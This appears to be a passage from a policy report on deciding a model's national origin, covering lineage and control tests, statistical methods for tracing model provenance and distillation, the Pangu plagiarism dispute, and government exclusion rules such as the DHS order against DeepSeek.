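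Someone who thinks it unfair to call Composer 2 Chinese might point to how much training Cursor did itself. The lineage test ignores that amount, but a rule based on where most of the computation took place would count it. Suppose Moonshot used 100 units of computation to make the base. If Cursor added 10, it would have done about 9% of the total, and the model would be Chinese under both rules. If Cursor added 300, it would have done 75%, and the model would be American under the computation rule but still Chinese under the lineage test.

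The US government set a similar threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited extra training for private versions of open-weight models. If the base model was large enough, the limit was a quarter of the original training, or 25 units in this example.

Computation is a poor measure of what a model has inherited, though. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny share of its total training computation but changes some of its most important behaviour. Conversely, Cursor could use three times as much computation as Moonshot to train on programming exercises and leave Kimi's treatment of Chinese politics almost unchanged, because few of those exercises involve it. A buyer would learn more by testing Composer 2 for the specific faults it is worried about than by calculating each company's share of the computation.

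GSA's June criteria would also have left the question open, because the result depends on which model counts as the "core model". If it is Composer 2, the product passes, since an American company develops, manages and operates it. The product fails if the core model is Kimi, the base model, and Moonshot counts as subject to Beijing's direction, influence or control. Cursor could have argued that Kimi was one of the permitted open-source components, but a base model is more than an incidental part of a language model.

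### Three other mixed cases

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. If Airbnb customised Qwen and ran it on its own servers in the United States, guests' messages would stay with Airbnb, and Alibaba could not change Airbnb's copy of the model.

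Whether this model passes the headquarters and control tests depends on who counts as its developer. If Airbnb retrained Qwen heavily, Airbnb has a fair claim to be the developer. If it made only small adjustments, Alibaba is still the developer and Airbnb is a user with its own settings. Applying these tests therefore still requires answering the question about fine-tuning, which they seemed to avoid.

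*Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) accuses both companies of building products on "Chinese Communist AI models". Apart from the word "Communist", this describes the models' lineage accurately, but it does not establish that anyone in China can see the data or direct the products. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees also asked the companies about their communications with the Chinese developers. The question was useful because regular technical help could give Alibaba an influence that a single download does not.

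The result is nearly the opposite when a Chinese company trains its own base model and then improves it on an American model's outputs. The improved model is Chinese by headquarters, control and lineage, and partly American by training data. Training on American outputs would not get it admitted to a government network, but it matters to the American model's owner, who has lost something valuable, and to officials trying to stop distillation. The training-data test matters more when an American developer trains on a Chinese model's outputs, which a phrase such as "developed using DeepSeek implementations" might be broad enough to cover.

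The last case is an American company that trains a model from scratch in the United States with many foreign researchers. It passes the tests of location, headquarters, control and lineage, and none of the five tests depends on the researchers' nationality. The outcome was less certain under GSA's March draft. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and a strict official could have treated its work on the Gemini models as components developed by a non-US entity. GSA almost certainly did not intend to ban Gemini. If the concern is that an employee will steal weights or sabotage training, vetting and access controls address it directly, and they apply to American employees too.

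| Test | Composer 2 | Airbnb's customised Qwen | Chinese model trained on American outputs | US model with foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training location | Mixed | Mixed, if Airbnb trained it further | China, or wherever the developer rented chips | United States |
| Headquarters | United States | United States or China, depending on who counts as the developer | China | United States |
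| Control | United States | United States or China, for the same reason | China | United States |
| Lineage | China | China | China | United States |
| Training data | Mixed | Mixed | Partly American | Mixed |

### Matching the test to the harm

Control is the best of the five tests for assessing the risk of leaks and foreign legal orders, as long as officials apply it to whoever runs the servers as well as to the developer. Headquarters is a quick first approximation. An agency that downloads weights and runs them itself has less reason to care about control or headquarters and more reason to care about lineage, because its remaining risk is in what the weights already contain. Lineage is also the right test for long-term dependence on a foreign supplier. Training data is mainly useful to officials pursuing distillation cases. The location of training matters for securing a training run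 or tracking chips, but it is a weak reason to accept or reject a finished model.

An agency that buys a finished product usually has several of these worries at once, so a single national label will not serve it well. Smalley reports that the House committees have recommended a standard for where models are sourced from and a ban on China-developed models in federal contract work. The ban would need the standard, at least to decide whether Composer 2 is China-developed. A standard that recorded control and lineage separately would list Composer 2 as American-controlled with a Chinese base. An agency could then trust Cursor to keep its code private and still decline to use a model that Moonshot had trained.

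## How a model's origin can be tested

Public filings usually show who controls an AI company, but a model's lineage is harder to establish. An outside developer, not an official, found that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Investigators who doubt a company's account can compare its model with models it may have been built on. How much they can prove depends mainly on whether they have the model's weights or can only send it questions.

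Researchers call the traits that identify a model its *fingerprint*. As *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains, a fingerprint usually comes from the model's own characteristics, whereas developers add a *watermark* on purpose.

### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer sets a network's weights to random numbers. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of them, and two developers who start separately will practically never draw the same ones. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a fingerprint from the starting weights persisted at every stage of training. Models with different starting weights kept different fingerprints even after training on the same data in the same order.

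*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this kind of shared ancestry. Each layer of a model contains thousands of processing units in an arbitrary order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. The random starting weights largely determine which unit ends up doing what. The test takes the same layer from two models and pairs each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position. If the models are unrelated, positions match only by chance. The test measures how closely the pairs follow the original order, combines the results from all layers and calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated.

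The researchers tried the test on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its parent's original training, an increase of more than a third. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

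A developer can defeat the basic test by rearranging a copied model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that tolerates rearrangement and changes in the model's design. It still recognised a model's parent after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Its error rate has no mathematical guarantee, but it behaved as a valid test should on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

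In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) compared five methods that need access to a model's internals, using a public benchmark called LeaFBench. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 100%, and their own method scored highest. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of unrelated pairs, the weakest method found only 37% of the related ones. The perfect score is limited evidence because none of the models in the benchmark had rearranged weights. But their method also did well when they tried to hide a model's origin. Adding random noise to the weights ruined the model before it hid the link to the original.

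Weight comparisons have other limits. They show that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Release dates can often help answer these questions. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that methods developed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images.

### Comparing answers

If a company keeps its weights private, investigators can still test the model's origin by sending it prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send a suspect model many unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record the next token it produces. They send the same prompts to the possible parent and to a set of *control models* that are not ancestors of the suspect model.

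The controls are necessary because competent models finish many sentences the same way. In one of the researchers' benchmarks, separately trained models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 agreed on 64%. A model therefore counts as a parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

The researchers tested over 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct (its *precision*), and it found 80–90% of true derivations (its *recall*). The largest of these models had about 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and the researchers assumed that developers were not trying to evade the test.

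The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell below 10% on the more varied of the two benchmarks. An investigator who compared a medical model only with general chatbots could mistake ordinary medical knowledge for shared ancestry.

Further training weakens the evidence of a model's origin, though it can change the model's answers more than the traces of that origin in its weights. When Zhu and colleagues compared outputs, some unrelated models looked more like Llama 2 than its own descendant, Code Llama, did. They could still easily link the two by testing their weights.

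Later query tests look for subtler similarities. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each prompt slightly and compares how the two models' responses change. It reports better results on LeaFBench than earlier query methods that need no extra training. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether a suspect model has inherited a parent model's decision boundaries, and reports a clear improvement over four earlier methods.

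The number of tokens that a service reports for each prompt is an unreliable clue to its model's origin. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found that matching counts are good evidence that two services split text and package requests in the same way, but they failed as a test of model family on data set aside for a final check. A company can adopt another developer's method of splitting text without using that developer's weights.

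The parent model's developer can run a much stronger test. Models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than earlier text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model shows better memory of text that came later in the parent's training. Because developers usually shuffle training data at random, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and obtained p-values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six. They also found strong evidence that a widely used research model had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one named in its documentation.

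This test requires a record of the order in which training data was fed to the parent model. A US agency that suspected a product contained Qwen would need that record from Alibaba.

### A query test in numbers

Suppose an agency suspects that an American coding assistant descends from a Chinese base model. It sends 1,000 prompts to the assistant, the Chinese model and ten controls. The controls agree with the assistant on 330 prompts on average, close to the rate that Nikolić and colleagues found for separately trained models. The closest control agrees on 400 and the Chinese model on 550. (These counts are invented for illustration.)

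The agency first tests whether the gap between 55% and 40% could be due to chance. The average of the two rates is 0.475, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 1,000), or about 0.022. The gap of 0.15 is 6.7 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of roughly one in 100 billion. This is far below the significance threshold, which starts at 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 because the agency is making ten comparisons.

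If the Chinese model had agreed on only 430 prompts, the gap would have been 1.4 standard errors and the p-value about 0.09, so the result would not have been significant. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates of agreement, the gap would be 4.3 standard errors, which is highly significant. That would rule out luck as the explanation, but the models would be no more alike than before, and the three-point gap might only mean that they learned from similar web pages. Nikolić and colleagues saw this in practice when using more prompts found more true derivatives but lowered precision.

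Mass screening can also flag more unrelated models than derived ones. Suppose officials screen 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from a banned one. A test with 85% recall would find 85 of those. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 9,900, it would add 495 false alarms, and only about 15% of the 580 flagged models would descend from the banned one. Raising that share to about 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report would not apply to such a search, because derived models made up 383 of the 531 in their larger benchmark.

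*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to produce a list that includes all of a model's true relatives with a chosen level of confidence. This limits missed relatives, but investigators would still have to check each model listed. Weight tests with extremely small p-values are better suited to large searches. Methods that produce only a similarity score may be less suitable, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) says the risk of unrelated models having matching fingerprints in a large registry needs further study.

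### Detecting distillation

Weight tests don't detect distillation, because the student never receives the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two started training from different random weights.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, tested for distillation by training small "shadow" models, some on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then measured whether a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning as well as the distilled shadows did. The test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. The study was preliminary and used only one teacher and one type of small student. A commercial model learns from far more varied data, and may pick up another model's answers from the public web without its developer intending to distil it.

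A teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking its answers, for example by slightly favouring certain tokens according to a secret rule. A student trained on those answers picks up the bias. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks passed reliably from a teacher to a student without significantly reducing what the student learned. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose the teacher's tokens specifically to make later detection easier, with little loss of quality in mathematics, conversation and coding.

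Checking for a watermark can take a lot of text. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Zhu and colleagues collected about a million tokens from each suspect model. They also cite earlier work in which a watermark that a model had learned did not survive further fine-tuning. A company that starts watermarking today cannot use the watermark to prove that somebody distilled its model last year.

### The Pangu dispute

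Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. Soon afterwards, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which argues that Huawei built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper suggests that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, which means expanding an ordinary model into one with many specialised parts, only some of which process any given token, and then training it further.

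For every layer, the group calculated how widely the weights were spread in four parts of the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other. This gave each model four curves running from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most pairs among the twelve models in the group's wider comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also showed that a model Alibaba was known to have upcycled kept curves much like its parent's.

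Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had followed the relevant standards when referencing other open-source code. The lab also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that the group's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, where it had been posted. Zhangxinyue (2025) reports that some commenters on Chinese forums argued that the spread of the weights was too crude a measure to show that models are similar. A former employee claimed that Huawei had reused parts of Qwen, according to an EE Times China story summarised in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

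The method was better than those commenters thought. Zhang and Goldstein later measured its accuracy on LeaFBench at 99.6%. But high average accuracy does not settle an individual case, and twelve models are a small sample for deciding that a correlation is exceptional. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. The spread of weights may also change gradually from layer to layer in similar ways in unrelated models, which would make their curves correlate. The accusers had good grounds for an investigation but had not proved their case. Huawei denied the accusation but provided no training records to support its denial. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin" and give no verdict.

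Pangu would have been a Chinese model whichever side was right, but in a similar dispute over an American product, the answer could determine whether a government agency may use it.

### Signatures, training records and bills of materials

Documents can help to settle such disputes, but they differ in how well they stand up to a dishonest developer.

*Signed weights* are the easiest to check. The developer runs the weight file through a mathematical function that produces a short code, called a *hash*, which changes if anyone alters the file. The developer then signs the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A buyer can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show how the signer obtained the weights, so a company could rename Qwen, sign it as its own work, and still produce a valid signature.

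*Training records* are much harder to fake. They include data lists, computing logs and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor can check that the first checkpoint looks random, compare it with the finished model and rerun a short stretch of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. By opening such records to an independent auditor, Huawei could have given far better evidence that it trained Pangu from scratch. If a dishonest developer left out the stage at which it copied another model, the earliest checkpoint in its records would not look random. It could also construct a fake starting point from the finished weights, which the rerun can help detect.

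Even honest developers have reasons to keep these records private. Kuditipudi and colleagues mention copyright liability and competition, and suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

An *AI bill of materials* is a list, usually machine-readable, of the models, datasets and software in a product. An entry for a base model might give its name, version, supplier, licence and hash. If the model turns out to have a fault, a buyer can search its bills of materials to find every product that contains the model. The buyer can also check the hash of any component that the developer used unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the buyer has to take the developer's word for which base model it fine-tuned.

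A dishonest developer can leave Qwen off the list, but requiring the list still gives the buyer a specific written statement to hold the developer to. If a weight test later contradicts that statement, the buyer has evidence that it was false. In US government contracts, a company that knowingly makes a false declaration could face penalties under the False Claims Act.

### Leads, contract disputes and bans

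A query test is good enough to justify further investigation. It is fairly cheap and does not need the developer's cooperation, and a mistake does little harm if the next step is a request for documents. It would be a poor basis for barring a company from government work. Even at 95% precision, one accusation in twenty is wrong, and precision would be much lower if few of the models tested had a prohibited origin.

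In an ordinary contract dispute, the buyer usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. A court can order the developer to let an expert examine its weights in confidence. A strong match with the base model, together with release dates and a bill of materials that omits that model, would normally be enough to prove the buyer's case.

A good weight test can prove to a very high standard that one of two models derives from the other, as long as investigators rule out a common ancestor. If Alibaba and an American company had both fine-tuned the same Llama model, their models would match even though neither company had copied the other. But officials enforcing a ban also have to decide which models are free of banned ancestry, and none of these tests can establish that. A negative result may mean that a model is unrelated to the banned one, or that its developer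 disguised the link or distilled the banned model. If the banned model's weights are private, officials may have nothing to compare. They can use the tests to catch false declarations, but for most models they will still depend on what developers declare.

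## Rules that exclude models by country of origin

Governments that distrust a foreign model usually start by restricting its use on their own employees' phones and laptops. Some also restrict what agencies buy and what contractors use, and a few have extended restrictions to banks, power companies and the public. Each step covers more people, and a smaller share of them know which model their software uses. Some rules target an app, while others target a company or the model weights themselves.

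### Government devices

Virginia became the third American state to ban DeepSeek from government devices on 11 February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin's order forbids state employees to download or use DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, and forbids contractors to do so on equipment the state owns or leases. The order also forbids anyone to use it over the state's wireless networks, so a visitor may open DeepSeek on her own phone using mobile data but not the office Wi-Fi.

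Technicians can enforce much of this by blocking the app and a few web addresses, but that won't stop someone from running a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a state server under another name. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced broader bills that named other Chinese models along with DeepSeek.

The US Congress began with the intelligence agencies' national security systems, where a law of December 2025 targeted DeepSeek, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision of this kind, which bans the DeepSeek application, "or any successor application or service", and requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing it, including from systems that contractors run. Agencies can make exceptions for national security and research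 if they reduce the risks.

A Senate bill would apply similar wording to every executive agency. It would cover the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The White House budget office would have 60 days to develop standards for removing them.

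Congress had used the same formula in 2022 to take TikTok off government phones. It suits TikTok, which people can use only through the company's app or website, but DeepSeek's weights can be run without either. An analyst who runs them on an agency server with American software is arguably not using any High Flyer application or service. The December 2025 defence authorization act avoided this gap by directing the Pentagon to remove AI *developed by* DeepSeek or High Flyer from its systems, which covers downloaded files as well as apps.

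Other governments' device bans vary in the same way. The South Korean ministries blocked access to DeepSeek's service. On 4 February 2025 Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from government systems. "Products" is broad enough to include the weights, although the public debate was mostly about the app.

### The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek

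The most important American exclusion so far is Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which the Department of Homeland Security announced in the Federal Register on 20 October 2026. Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the act, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, chaired by a senior White House budget official, recommends exclusions, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

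Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order months before the public heard of it. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the order at length, gives its original release date as 24 July 2026. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including approved-product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems immediately or seek an exception. The removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

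Mullin gave several reasons:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where intelligence agencies have broad authority to get into private companies' infrastructure.
- Creating an account on a DeepSeek-hosted service gives the company personal information, and the company may also track users and "digitally fingerprint" them.
- Officials' prompts could carry sensitive data to China, where it could yield intelligence on Americans or on government programmes.
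- Security researchers found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.
- The models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses.

Only the last of these applies to an agency that runs downloaded weights on its own machines, and Mullin stated it as a possibility. The order still treats the local copy the same as the app. Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American chatbots, since every major model takes in users' prompts.

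An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing, give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe any measures that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decides on each application. According to Bot Mutiny, agencies had to apply within 60 days after the order was issued, whereas Johnson reports that they must apply 60 days in advance. Bot Mutiny quotes the order, so its version is probably right. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. The notice does not explain how to count the 60 days.

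Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor network traffic, log more activity and flag anything unusual until they had finished removing DeepSeek. These steps are optional, which is odd given that he described the software as presenting "multiple threat vectors".

### One company or a whole country

DeepSeek is the only developer Mullin named, though almost everything he wrote about Chinese law and Chinese servers would apply equally to Alibaba or Moonshot. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen without violating the order, but other purchasing rules or the agency's own security office might prevent it.

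The 2018 act lets officials exclude any supplier they consider dangerous, whatever its nationality. The Pentagon has used it against Anthropic, a San Francisco company. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court backed Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon's supply chain, based on a broad reading of the act. Officials therefore don't need a country-of-origin rule to exclude a Chinese developer, but without one they have to exclude companies one at a time.

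John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, wants to replace that process with a general ban. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he praised the order and said his No Adversarial AI Act would keep all foreign-adversary models out of federal IT systems. Congress had not passed the bill when he made the statement on 19 October. As introduced in June 2025, the bill would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council publish and regularly update a list of AI from adversary countries. Agencies could use a listed model only under an exception, such as for research or testing, and a developer could ask to have its model removed from the list.

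A list would spare each agency from investigating a model's lineage itself. But the council would have to decide whether to include products such as Composer 2, which has an American developer and a Chinese base model. Developers can also publish new or renamed versions faster than the interagency council can meet to consider them.

Under section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021, the Pentagon already keeps a company list of this kind, which names "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Section 1260H only requires the department to publish the names (DLA Piper, 2026). A separate law has barred the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and a year later the ban will extend to buying many of their goods and services through others. The department announced an update to the list in February 2026, rescinded it, and expanded the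 list in June. Contract bans are a weak tool against open-weight models because people can download them for free without signing a contract with the developer.

### A contractor's product

Agencies get much of their software from contractors, who may have obtained the model inside it from someone else. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these third-party uses as a major tracking challenge. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is undefined, which makes them harder to track.

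Suppose a company in Virginia sells the Interior Department a tool that summarises public comments on proposed regulations. On a narrow reading of the phrase, the order covers the tool only if a DeepSeek model runs as part of it, while on a broad reading any use of DeepSeek during development is enough.

| How the company built the tool | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The tool sends comments to DeepSeek's servers | Covered | Covered |
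| The tool runs fine-tuned DeepSeek weights on a server in Virginia | Covered | Covered |
| The company fine-tuned an American model on DeepSeek's answers | Not covered | Covered |
| Programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the tool's code | Not covered | Covered |
| The company trained an American model with a method from a DeepSeek paper | Not covered | Arguable |

In software, an "implementation" is usually working code that carries out a method. That favours the narrow reading and makes the last row a poor candidate for a ban, since American researchers routinely use training methods that DeepSeek has published. The narrow reading also fits Mullin's reasons better, because an American model fine-tuned on DeepSeek's answers sends nothing to Hangzhou, although it could pick up a slant or a bad coding habit from them. But "developed using" seems to describe how someone made the product,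 so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to assume the broad reading.

Officials would struggle to enforce that reading. Weight comparisons do not detect distillation, and a programmer who asks DeepSeek for help with a few functions may leave no trace in the finished tool.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), a standard clause in government contracts, sets out the contractor's own duties. It prohibits a contractor from providing a banned supplier's products to the government or using them in performing the contract. The programmers in the fourth row could therefore break the clause, even on the narrow reading, if they used DeepSeek for work under the contract. The company's accountants could still use DeepSeek for the company's own books.

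Suppose the tool runs on fine-tuned DeepSeek weights and the company signed its contract in March 2026, before the order was issued. The order binds the company only once the contracting officer adds it to the contract, but the duty to report applies even before then. The company must search the government's online contractor registry for new orders at least once every three months. If it last searched on 1 October and the order appeared on 20 October, it could wait until 1 January to search again.

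Once the company finds the order, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything the order covers. When it identifies the DeepSeek weights, it has three business days to tell the contracting officer which product is affected and who supplied the banned component. Within another ten business days, it must describe what it did to prevent the problem and what it will do in future. The Interior Department was supposed to remove DeepSeek immediately, but it might learn only in January 2027 that it had been running it the whole time.

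The company might also never learn that the model came from DeepSeek. A reasonable inquiry covers only information the company already has, and the clause expressly does not require an audit. If a subcontractor supplied the model under a new name and nothing in the company's files mentions DeepSeek, the company can inquire honestly and find nothing. The clause requires contractors to pass most of its terms down to their subcontractors, but not the quarterly search, so a subcontractor that hasn't been told about the order may have no reason to check.

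If an officer adds the order to the contract and the company wants a waiver, its request must give the product's brand and the manufacturer's model number. Those details identify a router well, but a modified weights file may have neither. An AI bill of materials that names the base model and its version would be much more useful.

The rule is stricter for new bidders, who must search for orders before making an offer. For a Pentagon contract, they would look for orders from the Secretary of Defense, since Homeland Security's orders apply only to civilian contracts.

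### Critical infrastructure

The DeepSeek order applies only to the government and its suppliers. An American hospital, bank or power company can run DeepSeek unless a government contract or a sector regulator forbids it.

Taiwan's restrictions were broader from the start. On 31 January 2025 its Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, and the restrictions also covered public schools and state-owned companies. The ministry was mainly concerned that the service sends data to China, which does not happen when the weights are run locally.

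In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act under which the EU could designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in 18 critical sectors, such as energy, transport and banking. The proposal covers suppliers in general and does not name China or DeepSeek, and the Commission wrote it mainly with telecom equipment in mind. Because it targets companies, its effect on a German utility that downloads Qwen would depend on whether officials counted AI models among the sector's sensitive components and whether they regarded Alibaba as the supplier of a file downloaded from a public website.

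### Private use

No American rule in force prohibits private citizens or businesses from using a model because it is Chinese. Hawley's 2025 bill would have come closest to doing so. A ban on downloading published weights would face free-speech objections.

The foreign restrictions that have affected ordinary users rest mostly on privacy law. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in mid-February 2025 on the privacy regulator's recommendation and resumed them in late April after changing its practices. An American company that handled data the same way could have faced the same measures. Neither measure affected people who ran the model weights themselves.

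| Government | Who has to comply | Target |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea (ministries) | Government staff | App and hosted service |
| South Korea (privacy regulator) | DeepSeek | App |
| Australia | Government agencies | The company's products, arguably including weights |
| Taiwan | Agencies and critical infrastructure | Mainly the hosted service |
| Italy | DeepSeek | The company's handling of personal data |
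| European Union (proposed) | Operators in critical sectors | Suppliers from designated countries |

In the United States, the strongest push to address private use comes from the House investigation into companies such as Airbnb. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November. The investigators examined where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies obtain them. They drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, internal evaluation records, classified briefings, consultations with leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

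This method is good for learning why particular companies chose Chinese models, but much weaker for measuring how common the practice is. Three companies are too few to represent the American economy, and the committees singled out at least two of them because they used such models. Some of the developers the committees consulted sell models that compete with the Chinese ones.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee reached five main findings. First, they found that the use of Chinese models is widespread and poorly tracked. Second, they found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches these models at the price and performance customers want. Third, they attributed much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, and found that American firms help to supply training data. Fourth, they described open-weight release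 as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence and then charge for it, and said that the charging has begun. They cited an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funding that keeps loss-making developers going. Fifth, they found that the risks are growing as the models improve, and that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways Chinese models behave differently.

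The committees made 12 recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. The proposals closest to an exclusion rule are the provenance standard and the ban, subject to waivers, on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work.

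The committees thus stopped well short of Hawley's approach, even though their foreword compares Chinese models to Huawei's equipment. Their federal ban could still affect private customers. A software company that sells the same product to the Interior Department and to hotels would have to maintain two versions or remove the Chinese model for all its customers, and many would probably remove it. Companies with no government business could keep using Chinese models. The committees' first group of recommendations matters more for these companies, because a good, cheap American open-weight model would give them a reason to switch without a ban.

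## Whether a model's origin predicts its risks

An official who bars a model because it is Chinese is using its origin to predict what it will do. The argument for such a ban rests on four premises:

1. The Chinese government can compel a developer to serve its interests.
2. That power, or a developer's habit of complying in advance, leaves traces in the model or the service.
3. Users cannot find the traces or get rid of them.
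4. Suppliers from other countries are safer.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee make much the same argument in their foreword. They write that a company adopting a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing.

The strength of the premises depends on the harm. A user who runs the weights on its own servers avoids one of the four harms almost completely, but this doesn't prevent the other three because they come from the weights themselves.

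| Harm | Does running the weights on one's own servers remove it? |
|---|---|
| Data sent to foreign servers | Almost entirely |
| Hidden behaviour | No |
| Political slant | No, though further training can reduce it |
| Weak security or safeguards | No, though the user can add filters and limit what the model has access to |

Most of the reasons that Homeland Security gave for its DeepSeek order belong in the first row.

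### Compulsion and data

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, cites more specific Chinese rules that require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a US congressional commission on China, describes Beijing's goal as an open research system that "innovates within bounds set by the Party".

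Other governments have some of the same powers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold on servers abroad. A company can challenge the demand in an independent court, which is a real difference, but a French ministry may still prefer to keep its files out of reach of both governments.

A government's legal power over a developer matters most while the developer handles users' data. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. But an order to a developer such as Alibaba cannot change a model file that a customer has already downloaded.

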